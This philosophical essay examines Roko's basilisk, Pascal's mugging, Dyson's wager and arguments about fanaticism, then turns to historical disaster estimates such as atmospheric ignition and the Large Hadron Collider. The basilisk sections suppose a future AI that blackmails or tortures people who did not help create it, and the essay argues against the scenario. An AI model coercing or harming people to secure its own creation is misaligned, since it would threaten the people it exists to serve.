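Most forum users did not fear the basilisk. Commenters objected at once that the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat. Even RationalWiki describes the deleted discussion as full of counterarguments, though it also reports that some readers were alarmed. Roko mentioned one person at Yudkowsky's research institute who had had nightmares. In a 2016 survey of the forum's past and present users, 79.4% of about 1,600 respondents said they had never felt anxious about the basilisk, 8.8% said they had, and the rest said they had only because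 they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct, but feared that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit in anyone reading about it. His comment at the time partly supports this. He doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger, but also wrote that thinking about such AIs "in sufficient detail" was the only thing that could give them a motive for blackmail. So he took a class of similar threats seriously, but this does not mean he believed in this one.

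People still exaggerate the story. A 2026 book review in The New Republic says the basilisk "spawned" the Zizians, a group linked to six deaths. Ziz LaSota, for whom the group is named, did write about fearing torture by future AIs. This shows that the idea preoccupied one person, but it doesn't show that the idea caused the killings.

### Multiplying the factors

For someone who does not help, the expected harm is

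P(built) × P(punishing serves it) × P(it punishes) × P(it can reach the person) × harm

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Serious estimates of AI risk also multiply stages in this way.

The chance that people will build a superintelligent AI has become harder to dismiss. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how AI systems that design their own successors, a theoretical idea for half a century, have become a real possibility. But that isn't evidence that such a system would punish anyone. It may even count against the story, since any one donor would have contributed very little to an AI that emerged from many rounds of self-improvement.

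It is more doubtful that punishing people would benefit the AI. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that carrying out the threat would use up resources and gain nothing. Even if an unusual decision theory gave the AI some influence over people in its past, the AI would do best if they believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. To rule out such a bluff, people would need very detailed knowledge of the AI, which he thought nobody on Earth had.

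A benevolent AI would also have to be willing to torture people, and Yudkowsky put the chance of that at about zero. Later versions of the argument therefore don't assume the AI is benevolent. Finally, the AI has to reach its victim. It could find a living person fairly easily, but it would have to recreate a dead one from records that mostly no longer exist. The threat of torturing a copy would also influence only people who regard the copy's suffering as their own.

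The figures in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the product behaves.

| Condition | Invented probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People build such an AI | 1 in 10 | 10⁻¹ |
| Punishing non-helpers would serve it | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| It goes through with the punishment | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| It can identify or recreate this person | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose also that giving away all spare income is as bad as losing ten good years of life, and that each year of torture is as bad as losing 100. Fifty years of torture then equal 5,000 lost years. Multiplied by 10⁻⁸, that comes to about 26 minutes, far less than the ten years lost by giving the income away.

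Roko would not have accepted such a low probability. He later put the chance of being harmed by these ideas at about 1 in 500. At that probability, the expected loss from fifty years of torture is ten good years, which is exactly what a person would give up by helping. The dispute with Roko is therefore about whether the probability is small.

But someone who accepts the table can still conclude that they should help by assuming a longer punishment. If a billion years of torture are equivalent to 10¹¹ lost years, the expected loss becomes 1,000 years, a hundred times the loss from helping. The mugger raised his offer in the same way, except that here the frightened person raises the stakes himself.

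### The AIs left out of the sum

The calculation so far has considered only what happens to people who do not help. Helping is worthwhile only if

(q₀ − q₁) × H > C

where q₀ is the chance of suffering the harm H if you do not help, q₁ is the chance of suffering it if you do, and C is the cost of helping. Both chances have to include every AI that might inflict the harm. The table estimates q₀ for one AI, and the argument silently sets q₁ to zero.

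Critics found the same gap in Pascal's wager. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could use Pascal's reasoning just as well, which became known as the many-gods objection. The objection also covers gods who reverse the rewards, such as one who admits only atheists to heaven. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes a "Professor's God", who rewards people for remaining sceptical without evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master", who punishes exactly those who wager for him.

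AIs of this kind are just as easy to imagine. One might punish people who gave in to blackmail, because giving in encourages it. Another might hate existing and blame everyone who helped to build it, like the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". A third might reward people who stayed out of the matter. LaSota feared the opposite of what Roko did, that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture those who persisted in trying to save the world. Nobody has observed any evidence that favours Roko's AI over one of these. Yudkowsky raised the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion, and by 2020 Roko was arguing that the many-gods objection defeats the basilisk.

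### How exact the cancellation has to be

The harm drops out only if q₀ and q₁ are almost exactly equal, as with the mugger's opposite promises. Duncan works out the condition for Pascal's case in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. Some critics say that any chance of a god who favours sceptics defeats the wager. Duncan answers with two lottery tickets and an urn of a million marbles, all black except for one white one. One ticket wins if you draw a black marble, and the other wins if you draw the white one. If the prize is infinite, the tickets have the same expected value, yet it would be absurd not to care which you got.

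He therefore replaces the infinite reward with an arbitrarily large finite one, H, so that probabilities matter again. Christian belief then has a higher expected value than disbelief if and only if

p(Christian-favouring god) − p(sceptic-favouring god) > f / H

where f is a finite number that depends on the ordinary benefits and costs of each choice. As H grows, the right-hand side approaches zero.

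For the AIs, the corresponding threshold is C / H. If the torture lasts a billion years and the cost is ten years, q₀ has to exceed q₁ by only 10⁻⁸, which is 1% of the product in the table. If the torture lasts ten trillion years, a difference of one millionth of that product is enough. Nobody can judge the motives of imaginary machines that precisely.

There are arguments for treating the basilisk differently from the mugger. An AI with almost any goal might prefer to have existed sooner, because it could have done more towards that goal, while few AIs would gain from frightening helpers away. The forum post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that the AI would come from our own planet, perhaps within decades, and would be causally connected to the people it threatens. The mugger's magic has none of these advantages. These are reasons to take some future AI seriously, but not to please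 any particular one. Each possible AI would want people to build it instead of a rival, so a gift to one could bring punishment from another. The post replies that AIs capable of influencing the past could also cooperate with one another. But they could then agree not to waste resources on torture, and a human donor cannot know what they would agree to.

Duncan argues that nobody has good enough reason to judge the Christian-favouring god more probable than the sceptic-favouring one, so the wager does not determine what to do. This argument does not require exact symmetry between the two gods, and it is also the better objection to the basilisk. Anyone who insists on precise numbers for q₀ and q₁ will almost certainly find some difference between them, and a large enough H will turn that difference into an overwhelming reason either to help or to hinder. Admitting that we don't know which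 is larger lets us decide on ordinary grounds, such as what else the money could do. This departs from expected-value reasoning that assigns a single credence to every claim, so it needs its own defence.

### Refusing to be threatened

Another reply works even if Roko's AI is more probable than its opposites. A threat is useful only if it might change what someone does. If the AI can predict that you would never give in, it gains nothing by threatening you, so the second factor in the table falls towards zero. Being willing to give in raises that factor. LessWrong therefore recommends a credible commitment never to yield to blackmail, while still accepting trades that benefit both sides.

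Yudkowsky illustrates the policy with a game in which two players divide $10. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other player slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so they would do better with an even split. Yudkowsky loses $4 whenever he refuses, but players who know his policy have no reason to ask for more than half.

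The policy has limits. A human cannot easily prove a commitment, especially to a machine that does not exist. The AI might also threaten a whole population, and punish everyone who did not help in order to influence the few who are easily frightened. One person's refusal would then not remove the motive. Nor has anyone proved in general which decision theories resist blackmail. Still, the argument for helping depends on an AI that can predict people well enough for its threats to work, and such an AI would often notice who is not going to comply.

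### When the reasons favour one direction

Refusing to give in to threats does not protect people from a danger that does not depend on fear. An AI that would kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal would do so whether or not they would have given in to a threat.

The cancellation can also fail. Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger of superintelligence lies in the power it will confer, including lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, rather than in whether an AI escapes control. There is little reason to believe the opposite, that giving everyone expert help would make such technologies harder to build. A more serious reply is that the same help would speed up the development of vaccines and other defences. This benefit may be smaller or larger than the danger, and people can investigate which. For example, they could measure how much further novices get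 towards a dangerous product with an AI's help, and how much time the same AI saves a team designing a defence. The results would change the estimated difference between acting and not acting, whereas no experiment available today could show whether a future AI will punish or reward a donor's gift.

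## Dyson's wager: whether very small probabilities may be ignored

Someone who refuses the mugger or the basilisk can object that nobody knows the probabilities, or that complying might do as much harm as good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a choice to which neither objection applies, because the example specifies the probability and the direction of the effect, leaving only the question of whether a probability can be too small to matter.

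### The choice and the principle behind it

You have $2,000 to give to charity. One charity hands out bednets in countries with malaria, and you are certain that your money would prevent one death. Another does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson first proposed using it this way. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, minds running on positronium could live blissfully for ever, and there is a tiny chance that your donation would make this possible.

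Wilkinson's original wager offers infinitely many lives, but a large finite number raises the same question. Suppose the research has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating 10¹⁰³ good lives. If creating a good life is worth as much as saving one, the research is worth 1,000 lives in expectation and the bednets are worth one. A donor who maximises expected value will therefore fund the research, even though it will almost certainly fail and the bednets would have saved a life.

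Wilkinson gives the name "fanaticism" to the following principle:

For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that an ε chance of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

In this definition, V is chosen after v and ε, so a fanatic may still turn down a particular long shot. At odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, a prize of 10⁹⁰ lives is too small. But a fanatic cannot refuse every prize at those odds. If value is proportional to the number of lives, any V above v/ε is enough. A donor who maximises the expected square root of lives is also a fanatic, but needs V to be above v/ε², or 10²⁰⁰ lives in this case. Risk aversion alone therefore does not rule out fanaticism. The principle also has a negative form, which matters more for catastrophes: for any sure loss and any tiny probability, there is a loss so large that it is better to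 accept the sure loss than to run the tiny risk of the larger one.

Most people find this absurd, and Wilkinson replies that people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who wants to ignore a 1% risk. They are weaker evidence about a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because people can be wrong to round 1% down to zero without being wrong to round down much smaller probabilities.

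### The St. Petersburg game with lives as prizes

The problem goes back about three hundred years to the St. Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli devised. Suppose its prizes are lives saved instead of francs. You save two people if the first toss lands heads, four if the first head comes on the second toss, and so on, doubling each time. You play, get very lucky, and save 1,048,576 people. If you value lives without limit and maximise expected value, you should be willing to give up that result to play again, even though you would have an even chance of saving only two. You would make the same swap whatever the result, and you know this before you play, so the game is better than every one of its possible outcomes.

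*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) proves that every fanatic must rank some game above every prize it could pay. This includes fanatics who reject expected value, as long as they accept that an act is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The proof starts with any payoff x₀. Fanaticism guarantees a payoff x₁ such that a half chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, then a payoff x₂ such that a quarter chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on without end. A game that offers all these chances at once is better than any of its prizes.

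Beckstead and Thomas also show that fanatics must care more about infinite payoffs than about anything finite. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff beats a sure good, then the same chance of an infinite payoff beats it too. They imagine our descendants being almost sure that an infinite payoff is impossible, and able to spend vast resources either on building a utopia or on looking for a way to get the infinite payoff. Fanatics would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and would continue until they were completely certain it was hopeless, which might never happen.

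### Fifty thousand small trades

The best-known argument for accepting all this starts from choices that seem easy. In Beckstead and Thomas's story, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999 with each new offer.

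| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades, you will almost certainly die that night. Each trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first.

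Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three possible responses. You can be reckless, which is their word for fanatical, and accept that the last ticket is best. You can be timid, and hold that at some point a slight loss of probability outweighs any increase in the payoff, however large. Or you can deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. They mostly leave non-transitivity to others, but think readers may reasonably take it more seriously after seeing what the other two responses imply.

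Timidity is tolerable when the payoff is years of one's own life, because one could say that 10¹⁰⁰ years are already about as good as life can get, and stop trading there. It is harder to say that about other people's lives, and Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a raffle. There is a 10% chance that somebody draws the golden ticket, and if they do, a machine saves 1,000 people. A new design would save 10,000 people but has a 1% failure rate, and when it fails it still saves 999, so it is surely a better machine. The next design has the same failure rate and saves 100,000 people, or 998 when it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people or, when it fails, nobody. The raffle now offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people instead of a 10% chance of saving 1,000. A person timid enough to prefer the original machine has to reject at least one of the improvements,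 although each saves ten times as many people when it works and at most one fewer in the unlikely event that it fails.

### Why ancient Egypt comes into it

Philosophers have long used ancient Egypt to criticise the view that a world is as good as its average life. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives count towards the average. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid people have a similar problem. Suppose act A gives a 10% chance of creating a vast number of good lives, N, while act B gives a 0.01% chance of creating a much smaller number, n. A is obviously better. Now suppose a distant galaxy, which you cannot affect, will contain n good lives if and only if A would succeed.

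| | Probability 10% | Probability 0.01% | Probability 89.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives that A creates | N | 0 | 0 |
| Lives that B creates | 0 | n | 0 |
| Lives in the distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Total if you choose A | N + n | 0 | 0 |
| Total if you choose B | n | n | 0 |

In total, A gives a 10% chance of N + n lives and B gives a 10.01% chance of n lives. For every timid view, there are some numbers of this kind at which no increase in N makes up for the slightly lower probability. A galaxy that neither act affects would then prevent a person who holds such a view from preferring A, even though A itself adds far more lives than B, at a thousand times the probability.

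Wilkinson's version relies on stochastic dominance and does not need such a convenient match between the galaxy and your choice. One act stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and a higher chance for at least one level. It is hard to object to preferring the dominating act, since this amounts to replacing some outcomes with better ones without changing the probabilities. Dominance alone does not settle Dyson's wager, because the bednets give a better chance of at least one life, while the research gives a better chance of 10¹⁰³ lives.

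Uncertainty about the rest of the world can change this. Consider a smaller wager, between saving one life for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 1,400. Suppose you are very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains, measured in lives, and the probability of each total falls by only one part in 2,000 with each life above or below the most likely total. For any target for the total value of the world, saving one life makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if the rest of the world is exactly one life short. The long shot makes the difference if it pays off and the rest of the world is between one and 1,400 lives short. A shortfall in that range is at least 1,007 times as likely as a shortfall of exactly one. Even after multiplying by the 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the long shot is slightly more likely to make the difference, whatever the target, so it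 dominates saving one life.

If you reject fanaticism, you may want to refuse some long shot when you know what the rest of the world is like, but dominance requires you to accept it when you are uncertain enough about the rest of the world. Your choice today would then depend on how much you know about ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's Indology objection concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less well. Suppose that all the relevant uncertainty is about how its people lived, and that years of digging would remove it. You know that you would refuse the long shot whatever you found, but you have to accept it until you dig. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

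The example is somewhat artificial, because we can put a limit on how many people lived in the Indus Valley. The argument requires uncertainty with no limit in either direction, and the spread of that uncertainty has to grow as the probability shrinks. For a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance to be better than saving one life for certain, the spread would have to be around 10¹⁰⁰ lives. We aren't that uncertain about the Bronze Age, though we might be about the universe as a whole.

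### Russell's contradictions and Wilkinson's reply

Both arguments rely on attractive general principles. Separability means that when comparing two acts, you can ignore whatever is the same in both, such as a distant galaxy. Reflection means that if you would not prefer an act no matter what you learned, you should not prefer it now. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) proves that each principle leads to problems when combined with stochastic dominance.

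In discussing separability, Russell compares a St. Petersburg game for lives, W, with two slightly worse games, X and Y. W gives two lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. X and Y each give one life fewer than W at every probability, so W dominates both. By separability, playing W here and having the same result in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there.

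Russell then links the games with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives one less than twice the result of W. If it lands tails, they swap roles. X and Y each keep their original probabilities, but together they always give twice the result of W, as do the two copies of W. The pair judged better and the pair judged worse therefore always give the same total, so either separability is false or something matters besides the number of lives.

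Reflection also fails to support fanaticism. Suppose that you can play one of two independent St. Petersburg games, and that the second has slightly higher prizes. By dominance, the second game is better. But whatever it pays will be finite, and a fanatic would prefer an unplayed ticket for the first game to any finite prize. By reflection, the second game is then not better than the first, which contradicts dominance. Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore reject fanaticism, which the Indology objection was supposed to support.

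Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false. Weaker versions of the same principles, such as those limited to acts with finitely many outcomes, are consistent with fanaticism and still support it. But it is hard to justify believing a weaker version once the natural one has failed.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson tries to explain this by proposing that separability applies only when the background is statistically independent of the acts. In Russell's example, the same coins decide what happens here and in the distant galaxy, so the restricted principle does not cover it. What happened in ancient Egypt is independent of which charity you choose today, and the argument from background uncertainty requires only that. Wilkinson also offers a narrower form of reflection. If learning about Egypt would only add the same amount to every outcome of both acts, you would face essentially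 the same choice whatever you learned, so you may as well make it now. With the two St. Petersburg games, each possible discovery leaves you with a different comparison, so the narrower form does not apply.

This reply is good because it keeps separability in the cases that made separability attractive. But together with dominance, the restricted principle implies almost every ranking that expected value gives, for ordinary gambles as well as long shots, which is more than many people will want to accept. Anyone who thinks some risk aversion is reasonable must already reject one of the premises, and may then reject fanaticism too.

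### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli's answer to his own game was that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) lists proposed thresholds below which a probability may be ignored. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, something that reasonable people do not worry about. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances of dying within a day at 47 and at 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the idea today, sets his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion because he treats 50 tails in a row as something that will not happen. He thinks that the threshold may reasonably differ from person to person.

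Any of these thresholds rules out Dyson's wager, but none removes the unease that made people want a threshold. With Buffon's figure and no limit on value, a 1 in 9,999 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any sure good, while a 1 in 10,001 chance is ignored. Near the threshold, a chance of saving one person can be worth more than a slightly smaller chance of saving 10⁸⁰ people.

The rule also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI system will kill everyone in the next hundred years, which is far above Buffon's threshold. If the risk is spread evenly over the century's roughly 36,500 days, the chance on any particular day is about 1 in 3.7 million. Someone who treats each day as a separate outcome can therefore ignore every day, and so ignore the whole 1%. With enough detail about the time and manner of the disaster, the probability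 of each outcome falls below even Monton's threshold. Kosonen points out that grouping outcomes by their value does not help, since extinction on one day is slightly better or worse than extinction on the next.

Tail discounting, discussed by Kosonen and by Beckstead and Thomas, is a better version of the rule. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extreme ends, up to the threshold probability at each end. Dividing the 1% risk into separate days then no longer makes it negligible, because all the extinction days fall at the bad end and their probabilities are counted together. The ignored ends can still break ties, so a tiny chance of saving someone is better than no chance.

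This does not solve the problem of risks that add up. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose that there are 100,000 systems, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, and that firing one has a small cost. If every operator fires, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If the operators all follow Buffon's rule, they will avoid the cost, and the asteroid will almost certainly hit. Kosonen gives a similar case in which people fire guns into the air at a celebration. Everyone enjoys it, and each person's chance of being hit by a falling bullet is negligible, but somebody will very probably be hit.

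Discounters could reply that people should consider what everyone can achieve together. An operator would then fire if theirs were one of 100,000 systems but not if it were the only one, even though their own chance of success is the same in both cases. What a person ought to do would depend on the choices facing distant strangers, which is the kind of dependence the Egyptology argument was about.

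Ignoring small probabilities can cause trouble even for one person. Someone who uses Buffon's threshold would highly value a ticket with a 1-in-5,000 chance of saving a million people. But if the ticket is valid only when a die lands on six, its chance of success falls to 1 in 30,000, which is below the threshold. They would then sell it for a penny before the roll and, after a six, pay a great deal to get it back. Kosonen shows that a trader can exploit such reversals, so that a discounter pays for something they could have kept for nothing. Whether this is a serious flaw depends partly on whether people can commit themselves in advance, which a person who maximises expected value does not need to do.

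### A ceiling on value

The other common escape leaves the probabilities alone and limits the values. Suppose that the value of N lives is

V(N) = N / (1 + N/K)

with K equal to 10 billion. This is one of many possible formulas, and the choice of K is arbitrary. Saving a thousand people is worth almost exactly 1,000, but no number of lives can be worth more than 10 billion. A 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of anything at all is then worth at most 10⁻⁹⁰ of a life, and the bednets win easily. Nobody has to decide which probabilities to ignore. There is no St. Petersburg problem either, since the game has a finite value below that of its largest prizes.

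The drawback is that even large differences in the number of people saved can count for almost nothing. With this formula, saving a trillion people for certain is worth about 9.901 billion, while a 99% chance of saving 10²⁰ people is worth about 9.900 billion. One should therefore take the certain trillion, even though the alternative would almost certainly save a hundred million times as many. Multiplying the number of people in each option by the same amount can also reverse the ranking. A 10% chance of saving 20 people is better than saving one for certain, but a 10% chance of saving 20 trillion is worse than saving one trillion for certain.

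A floor on badness is even harder to accept. If the same formula applies to deaths, one should prefer a 99% chance of 10²⁰ deaths to the certainty of a trillion. In a more disturbing example from Kosonen, one act leads to many unhappy lives if a fair coin lands heads and gives one person a lollipop if it lands tails. Another act leads to far more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. If the first act's outcome on heads is already close enough to the floor, the extra lollipop makes the second act better.

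If the ceiling applies to the total value of the world, ancient history also matters, because the more good lives there have been, the less it matters to help anyone now. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records. Suppose a happy past would contain the equivalent of 10¹⁵ good lives and a miserable past almost none, and the chance of forgery is one in a million. Under the formula above, a life saved after the happy past is worth only about 10⁻¹⁰ of a life saved after the miserable one. An act that saves ten people only if the records are fake is then worth about a hundred times as much as an act that saves 1,000 people if the records are genuine, so the ceiling favors the kind of bet on a remote possibility that it was supposed to prevent.

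Finally, a person who is only partly convinced that value has no limit may have to act as if they were fully convinced. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who divides their credence between several moral theories and combines them as expected utility theory requires, by taking a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If a theory with any positive weight has no ceiling, the sum has no ceiling either. Someone with 99% credence in a ceiling would therefore still behave as a fanatic, unless they handled moral uncertainty differently, such as by following the theory they think most likely.

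### Ranking by dominance alone

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* proposes a weaker requirement, on which an act is wrong only if some alternative stochastically dominates it. If you knew everything about the rest of the world, this rule would be extremely permissive. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, it would let you prefer a 51% chance of saving ten people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. But given enough uncertainty about the rest of the world, the 50% chance of saving 1,000 stochastically dominates, by the same reasoning about targets as before. The rule then agrees with expected value in ordinary choices, even though it doesn't assume expected value.

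How far the agreement extends depends on how uncertain we should be about the amount of value in the universe. Tarsney argues that we should be very uncertain, because we don't know how many planets are inhabited. As Wilkinson summarises the result, dominance then requires a reasonable person to take many long shots with probabilities of at least one in a billion, and probably some that are much less likely. Below the true limit, whatever it is, you may accept or refuse the long shot. Russell calls this a half-hearted rejection of fanaticism, because the rule never implies that you should refuse.

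Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people who find fanaticism absurd should not claim that reason forbids bets on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. In its general form, that claim conflicts with three modest principles: preferences should not go round in a circle, a weak form of dominance holds, and any outcome could have been better or worse. He recommends a middle position, in which reason requires neither choice. The drawback is that this position gives no advice about whether to take Dyson's wager.

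### Which probabilities are affected

The table applies these views to a choice between saving one life for certain and a chance of a very large benefit. The ceiling column uses the invented limit of 10 billion and leaves out value that already exists elsewhere.

| Chance of the large benefit | Buffon's threshold | Monton's threshold | Most it can be worth with the ceiling | Dominance, with Tarsney's view of the universe |
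|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | counts | counts | 100 million lives | take it if the benefit is large enough |
| 1 in a million | ignored | counts | 10,000 lives | take it if the benefit is large enough |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | ignored | ignored | a hundred-millionth of a life | perhaps optional |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | ignored | ignored | 10⁻⁹⁰ of a life | perhaps optional |

None of these views gives a reason to ignore a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone. Kosonen reaches the same conclusion about existential risk in general. Even the very conservative estimate she cites for an AI catastrophe this century, at least 1 in 1,000, is ten times Buffon's threshold. People who dismiss a 1% risk as "Pascalian" may think the true probability is much lower, but they cannot justify dismissing a 1% risk with a theory of small probabilities.

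At a probability of one in a million, only the old thresholds make a difference. A one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, or about 4,400 if the ceiling formula applies to deaths, but Buffon's and Condorcet's rules would count it as zero. This is a stronger reason to reject their thresholds for public decisions than to dismiss the risk. They based their figures on dangers to one man on one day. Buffon would also ignore a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing everybody, which means 400,000 expected deaths.

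The probabilities are much smaller when you ask how far a single act changes the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and your donation would lower it by one in a trillion. If you ignore the possibility that your donation makes a difference whenever that possibility is too unlikely, Buffon's threshold rules the donation out and Monton's does not. Tail discounting keeps the donation's effect in the calculation even at Buffon's threshold, because a catastrophe with a 10% chance is not an extreme tail outcome. Tarsney thinks most real choices have this form. A voter slightly changes the odds in an election that either side might win, and someone who works on AI risk slightly changes the odds of a catastrophe that may or may not happen. He argues that how things turn out should matter, rather than the difference one person makes, and that in such cases neither tail discounting nor a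 ceiling is necessarily less fanatical than expected value.

A ceiling still limits how much such a shift can be worth. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives and puts no limit on value should prefer an act that lowers the risk by only 10⁻³⁰ to saving 10²¹ people for certain. With the ceiling of 10 billion, the same act is worth less than 10⁻¹⁹ of a life.

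## Atmospheric ignition, a collider and an asteroid: three disaster claims put to the test

Unlike Dyson's wager, real disaster claims don't come with a stated probability, so someone has to estimate it before applying any rule about small probabilities. Physicists have had to do this for claims that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air, that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, and that an asteroid might hit it.

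### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. The atmosphere is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If the bomb started this reaction and the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to continue, it would spread around the planet.

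J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton later recalled that they both thought more experiments were necessary. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, worked on the problem in Berkeley. Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, quoted in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and had persuaded Teller almost at once.

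The detailed argument that survives is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test. It compares two rates. Air at temperature T gains energy from fusion at a rate G(T), and loses energy at a rate L(T) because its electrons give off X-rays. The atmosphere is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby. The reaction can sustain itself only if gains exceed losses, so the report calculates a "safety factor":

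S(T) = L(T) / G(T)

If S(T) is above 1 at every temperature the bomb can produce, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps most nuclei apart. They also assumed that each reaction released as much energy as the most energetic plausible reaction, and that all of this energy heated the air. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, but reaching the temperatures where it was smallest would have taken bombs far larger than any then planned.

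The report allowed for a remote chance that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, as Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did that work in the early 1950s. They built an accelerator to measure the reactions and found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, describes a new calculation for an explosion of 375 megatons, nearly 19,000 times the size of Trinity. In this calculation, the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion, even with a fusion rate well above the measured one.

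### Three in a million

Nobody has traced the best-known number from this episode to a calculation. In a 1959 interview published by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no risk estimate in the 1946 report, nor anything from which to derive one. Later writers disagree on the figure. Horgan gives one in three million, while a 2025 paper on AI oversight gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high.

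Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected it. This is weak evidence, since Compton died in 1962. But if Kent is right, Compton was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, given the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive.

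When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. Elsewhere Bethe objected to giving any probability, writing that ignition "is simply impossible". That fairly describes what the calculation shows, but a person can agree and still think the calculation might contain a mistake.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

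This distinction mattered for the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, critics feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with arguments each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. According to several physical theories, such a black hole would evaporate immediately. If it did not, it should keep any electric charge it had. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the collider produces, so they would have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped and captured some of them long ago. A stable black hole with no charge would either grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

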